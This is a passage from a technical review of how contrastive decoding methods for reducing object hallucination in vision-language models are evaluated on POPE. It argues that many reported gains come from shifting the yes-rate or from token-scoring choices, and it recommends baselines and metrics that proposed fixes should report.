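Yin and colleagues found the same shift in their own greedy runs. They also tested the model on the degraded input alone. On the random COCO questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B's yes-rate fell from 39.2% to 28.2% with the noisy picture. The false alarm rate implied by their figures also fell, from 2.1% to 1.5%, so the noise did not make the model hallucinate more objects. Because the noise made the model answer "no" more often, subtracting the scores from the noisy picture pushes the final answer towards "yes".

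Whether answering yes more often improves accuracy depends on how often the model already did so. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered yes too rarely on the random COCO questions, and VCD raised its accuracy from 87.1% to 88.6%. On the adversarial GQA questions, the model already answered yes 54.0% of the time. VCD raised that rate to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

Yin and colleagues built two methods that have nothing to do with hallucination to show how little such a gain proves. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt. The other changes the answer to yes whenever the probabilities of yes and no differ by less than a constant τ. Since the two probabilities add up to almost one, this just lowers the threshold for answering yes from about 50% to about (1 − τ) ÷ 2, which is 40% when τ is 0.2.

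The table shows their results, in percent, for LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO with greedy decoding. The false alarm rates are calculated from the accuracy and yes-rate. SID (self-introspective decoding) is related to VCD, but its second run uses the original picture and keeps only the image tokens that receive the least attention.

| Method | Accuracy, random | Yes-rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy, adversarial | Yes-rate | False alarm rate |
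|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 39.2 | 2.1 | 83.6 | 42.6 | 9.0 |
| VCD | 88.6 | 46.4 | 7.8 | 81.9 | 53.1 | 21.2 |
| SID | 87.9 | 42.4 | 4.5 | 82.3 | 47.9 | 15.6 |
| Added prompt | 87.6 | 40.2 | 2.6 | 83.7 | 44.0 | 10.3 |
| Threshold shift | 89.6 | 44.2 | 4.6 | 83.6 | 50.1 | 16.5 |

The threshold shift scored higher than VCD on both versions. This does not prove that VCD itself works by shifting the threshold, but the error rates also suggest that it does. VCD slightly lowered d′, which measures how well the model tells present objects from absent ones, from about 2.7 to 2.5 on the random version and from 2.1 to 1.8 on the adversarial one. The model's score on the random version rose because it answered yes more often.

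Under greedy decoding, VCD did no better on tests other than POPE. LLaVA-1.5's perception score on MME fell from 1475 to 1390, and the share of its captions with a hallucinated object rose from 21.6% to 25.4%.

### Whether the correction depends on the hallucination

A correction aimed at hallucination should treat a false yes differently from a true one. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, tested whether VCD does this. They used the POPE questions to which LLaVA-1.5-7B answered yes, 257 about absent objects and 3,453 about present ones. They measured how far VCD moved the margin on each question, then calculated how often it pushed a randomly chosen false yes further towards no than a randomly chosen true yes. A correction unrelated to hallucination would do so 50% of the time. VCD did so 52.3%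 of the time, with a confidence interval that included 50%.

On average, VCD pushed both groups towards yes, by 3.3 for the false answers and 3.6 for the true ones. It moved 96.5% of the hallucinated answers further in the wrong direction, so a larger α would make matters worse. From the eighth layer onwards, linear probes could detect whether the object was present, so the model had the information it needed. But the model's state with the noisy picture contained much of the same information, and Bendre and colleagues conclude that the subtraction largely cancels it.

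A result near 50% could also mean that the test was too crude, so they checked it with an artificial correction designed to suppress hallucinations. This correction scored 88.5%. They also estimate that the test would have detected a selective effect 1/24 the size of VCD's average push.

The simplest experiment replaces the correction with the same constant for every question. The next table gives accuracy in percent on all 9,000 questions. ICD (instruction contrastive decoding) keeps the picture but uses a misleading instruction for the second run.

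| Method | Greedy decoding | With the correction | With the correction's average as a constant | With the best constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 85.5 | 85.0 | 86.5 | 86.9 |
| ICD | 85.5 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 86.9 |
| SID | 85.5 | 85.9 | 86.4 | 86.9 |

The best constant has a small unfair advantage because Bendre and colleagues chose it on the same questions they used to test it. The averages don't depend on the correct answers, and for VCD and SID they still beat the original corrections. This means that the part of those two corrections that varied from question to question made the results worse.

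This experiment also covers questions that the model would otherwise answer no, which the first experiment left out. VCD's gains come mostly from these questions, and its correction could in principle be selective there. If the correction had been selective enough to help, replacing it with its average would have lowered accuracy.

SID is a less clear case. It pushed true answers towards yes by 3.1 and false ones by only 1.6, and scored 69.1% on the selectivity test. Subtracting a suitable constant could cancel the shared push and leave the difference. But SID's d′, calculated from its published accuracy and yes-rate, is about 2.2, compared with 2.3 for greedy decoding, so the difference did not improve discrimination overall.

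In captions, random noise worked at least as well as the real correction. With VCD, 57.2% of LLaVA-1.5's captions contained a hallucinated object. The figure was 51.4% when Bendre and colleagues instead added random numbers of similar size to the scores, and 50.0% with greedy decoding. Greedy decoding also gave the fewest hallucinations with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B. The layer-by-layer analysis covers only LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE.

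### A partial defence

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, accept much of this criticism of VCD but argue that some similar methods work. Their example is AvisC (attentional vision calibration), whose second run keeps only the image tokens that attract unusually high attention. On POPE, AvisC raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's recall from 74.4% to 76.0% and lowered its false alarm rate from 8.1% to 7.0%, whereas VCD and SID raised both recall and the false alarm rate. They call AvisC's result genuine suppression of hallucination.

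But the baseline again used random sampling, which produces errors of both kinds. Bendre and colleagues tested the same model on the same 9,000 questions using greedy decoding without any correction. Their figures imply a recall of 76.7% and a false alarm rate of 5.7%, both better than AvisC's. The two teams' set-ups may differ in other ways, so AvisC may still be useful, but POPE results have not yet shown that it is.

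*CONCOR*'s benchmark shows a picture, lists five objects labelled A to E and asks which one is visible, so a bias towards answering yes cannot raise accuracy. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy was 71.1% without a correction, 69.2% with VCD, 77.5% with ICD, 81.5% with SID and 83.1% with AvisC. The researchers also measured, before any token was chosen, whether each correction raised the visible object's score relative to the average score of the absent ones. AvisC did so for 98.3% of the questions and VCD for 41.6%. Tripling the strength of the correction raised AvisC's accuracy to 87.2% and lowered VCD's to 63.3%.

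This is the best evidence that contrastive methods differ, and it counts further against the original one. It is weaker evidence that AvisC adds information about the picture. If the second run scores all five options about equally, the correction only multiplies the existing differences between them. When the visible object already scored highest, its lead grows and random sampling picks it more often. A stronger correction would then help more, as it did in this experiment. This experiment also used random sampling, so repeating it with greedy decoding would show whether AvisC changes the model's preferred answer or only makes the model choose it more often.

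### Which tokens count as yes and no

Gains of one or two points are also meaningful only if everyone reads the answers the same way. Li and colleagues matched words in the model's text, but a script can instead compare the scores of "yes" and "no" at the first position. This always gives an answer but requires choosing which tokens represent the two words. Jayakumar and Thilak examined that choice in an October 2026 audit.

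LLaVA-1.5's vocabulary has four tokens for "yes" (lower case or capitalized, with or without a space in front) and four for "no". The prompt ends with "ASSISTANT:", so the model starts its answer with the capitalized form that has a space in front. The scoring error described earlier came from comparing the lower-case forms without a space. Of the model's 1,644 no answers on the adversarial version, 924 were scored as yes, which turned 660 correct answers into hallucinations and 264 misses into correct answers.

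The next table gives F1 on the adversarial version for five models. The second column uses LLaVA-1.5's two unspaced lower-case tokens, the third uses its full set of eight, and the fourth uses the right tokens for each model.

| Model | Two tokens | Eight tokens | Model's own tokens | Text matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 76.1 | 82.2 | 82.2 | 82.2 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 77.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
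| InstructBLIP | 70.7 | 81.8 | 81.8 | 66.7 |
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral | 66.7 | 0.0 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 66.7 | 0.0 | 84.6 | 84.6 |

The last two models number their tokens differently, so LLaVA-1.5's token numbers refer to unrelated text in them, and using those numbers gives either a constant yes or a constant no. Text matching agrees with the fourth column for every model except InstructBLIP, where the text-search error mentioned earlier causes the mismatch. Neither approach is safe unless someone checks the model's output.

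For LLaVA-1.5, the choice of tokens used to read the model's answers changes F1 by 6.1 points. Jayakumar and Thilak surveyed six papers that report corrections for this model, and five of them claim gains smaller than that on the adversarial version of POPE, from 0.7 to 5.8 points. None of the six states how it read the answers, though the audit found no evidence that any of them used the wrong tokens. A comparison within one paper is still informative if both numbers come from the same script, but a gain over another paper's published baseline is very weak evidence of an improvement.

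The prompt format also affects the results. On 500 adversarial questions, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral answered yes 54.6% of the time with LLaVA-1.5's prompt format and 41.4% with its own. Switching to its own format lowered recall from 91.2% to 78.8% and raised precision from 83.5% to 95.2%, so F1 fell by only one point, from 87.2 to 86.2. A researcher who used different formats for the baseline and the correction could wrongly credit the correction with the gain in precision.

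### Nine corrections that did not beat the baseline

After settling how to read the model's answers, Jayakumar and Thilak tried nine corrections of their own on LLaVA-1.5-7B, using the adversarial questions. Most lowered the score for yes when a signal suggested that the model was unsure. These signals included how well the named object matched the picture according to CLIP and how evenly the model spread its probability over possible tokens. One control lowered the score for yes by the same amount on every question, and another method was a version of VCD. They published results for eight of the nine, including one at two strengths.

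None reached the baseline's F1 of 82.2. The table shows some of them, with error counts calculated from the precision and recall.

| Method | F1 | True positives | False positives | Misses | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.2 | 1,174 | 182 | 326 | 508 |
| CLIP match | 81.7 | 1,115 | 114 | 385 | 499 |
| Spread of probability | 81.6 | 1,118 | 121 | 382 | 503 |
| Version of VCD | 81.7 | 1,116 | 123 | 384 | 507 |
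| Same reduction for every question | 81.1 | 1,087 | 92 | 413 | 505 |

The uncorrected model already leaned towards no, with more misses than hallucinations, so lowering the score for yes reduced the less common error but made the more common one worse. The CLIP method removed 68 hallucinations and added 59 misses.

Judged by accuracy, though, every method in the table did slightly better than the baseline. The methods appear to fail only when judged by F1, which favors yes answers. At an F1 of 82, changing a group of yes answers to no raises the score only if fewer than about 41% of them were right. The CLIP method changed 127 answers from yes to no, and 59 of them (46%) had been right, so F1 fell while accuracy rose by 0.3 points. Differences this small are not evidence for or against any of the methods, and the uniform reduction did about as well as the methods that used a signal from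 the picture.

The signals were too weak to do better. CLIP's average match was only slightly higher for true positives (0.151) than for false positives (0.138). Attention to the image was misleading, because the model attended to it slightly more when it was wrong. Jayakumar and Thilak's version of VCD also pushed the model towards no, whereas the original pushes it towards yes. Their version adds the noise after the image encoder and bases the answer on the difference between the two runs. ICD, too, lowered the yes-rate slightly in Bendre and colleagues' tests. Contrastive corrections therefore tend to move the threshold for answering yes, but the direction depends on how the second run is set up.

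Shifting this model towards yes would have been the more promising experiment. With a d′ of 1.95 and a neutral threshold, its F1 would be about 83.5, an estimated gain of 1.3 points. Three of the six surveyed papers report smaller gains for their methods.

### Comparisons that a proposed fix should report

Any correction tested with yes/no questions should be compared with a baseline that lacks it, using greedy decoding for both. Yin and colleagues recommend checking whether a method changes how the model picks its tokens, since that alone can raise the score. The two runs also need the same prompt, numerical precision and script for reading answers. Jayakumar and Thilak suggest recording the first token of every answer and publishing the individual predictions, so that others can recalculate the results.

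The second comparison is with a plain threshold shift, in which the researcher adds one constant to the margin, chosen on separate questions. If the correction does no better than the constant, running the model a second time has added no benefit. In VCD, the second run roughly doubles the computation for each answer. For closed models whose scores are hidden, researchers can replace the constant with an added sentence, such as Yin and colleagues' prompt.

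Papers should report the yes-rate and the rates of misses and false alarms alongside accuracy or F1, separately for each version of POPE. A method that reduces both misses and false alarms relative to greedy decoding has improved discrimination, while one that reduces one and increases the other may only have moved the threshold for answering yes. Yin and colleagues also ask for the number of correct answers that a method turns into wrong ones, which can't be seen in the totals.

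When a correction reduces one kind of error but increases the other, the fairest test is to shift the baseline until its yes-rate matches the corrected model's, then compare accuracy. Yin and colleagues' results for LLaVA-1.5-13B happen to come close to this test. On each of the three versions of POPE, VCD and the prompt "Answer Yes if possible" produced yes-rates within two points of each other, and accuracy was 0.7 to 1.1 points higher with the prompt.
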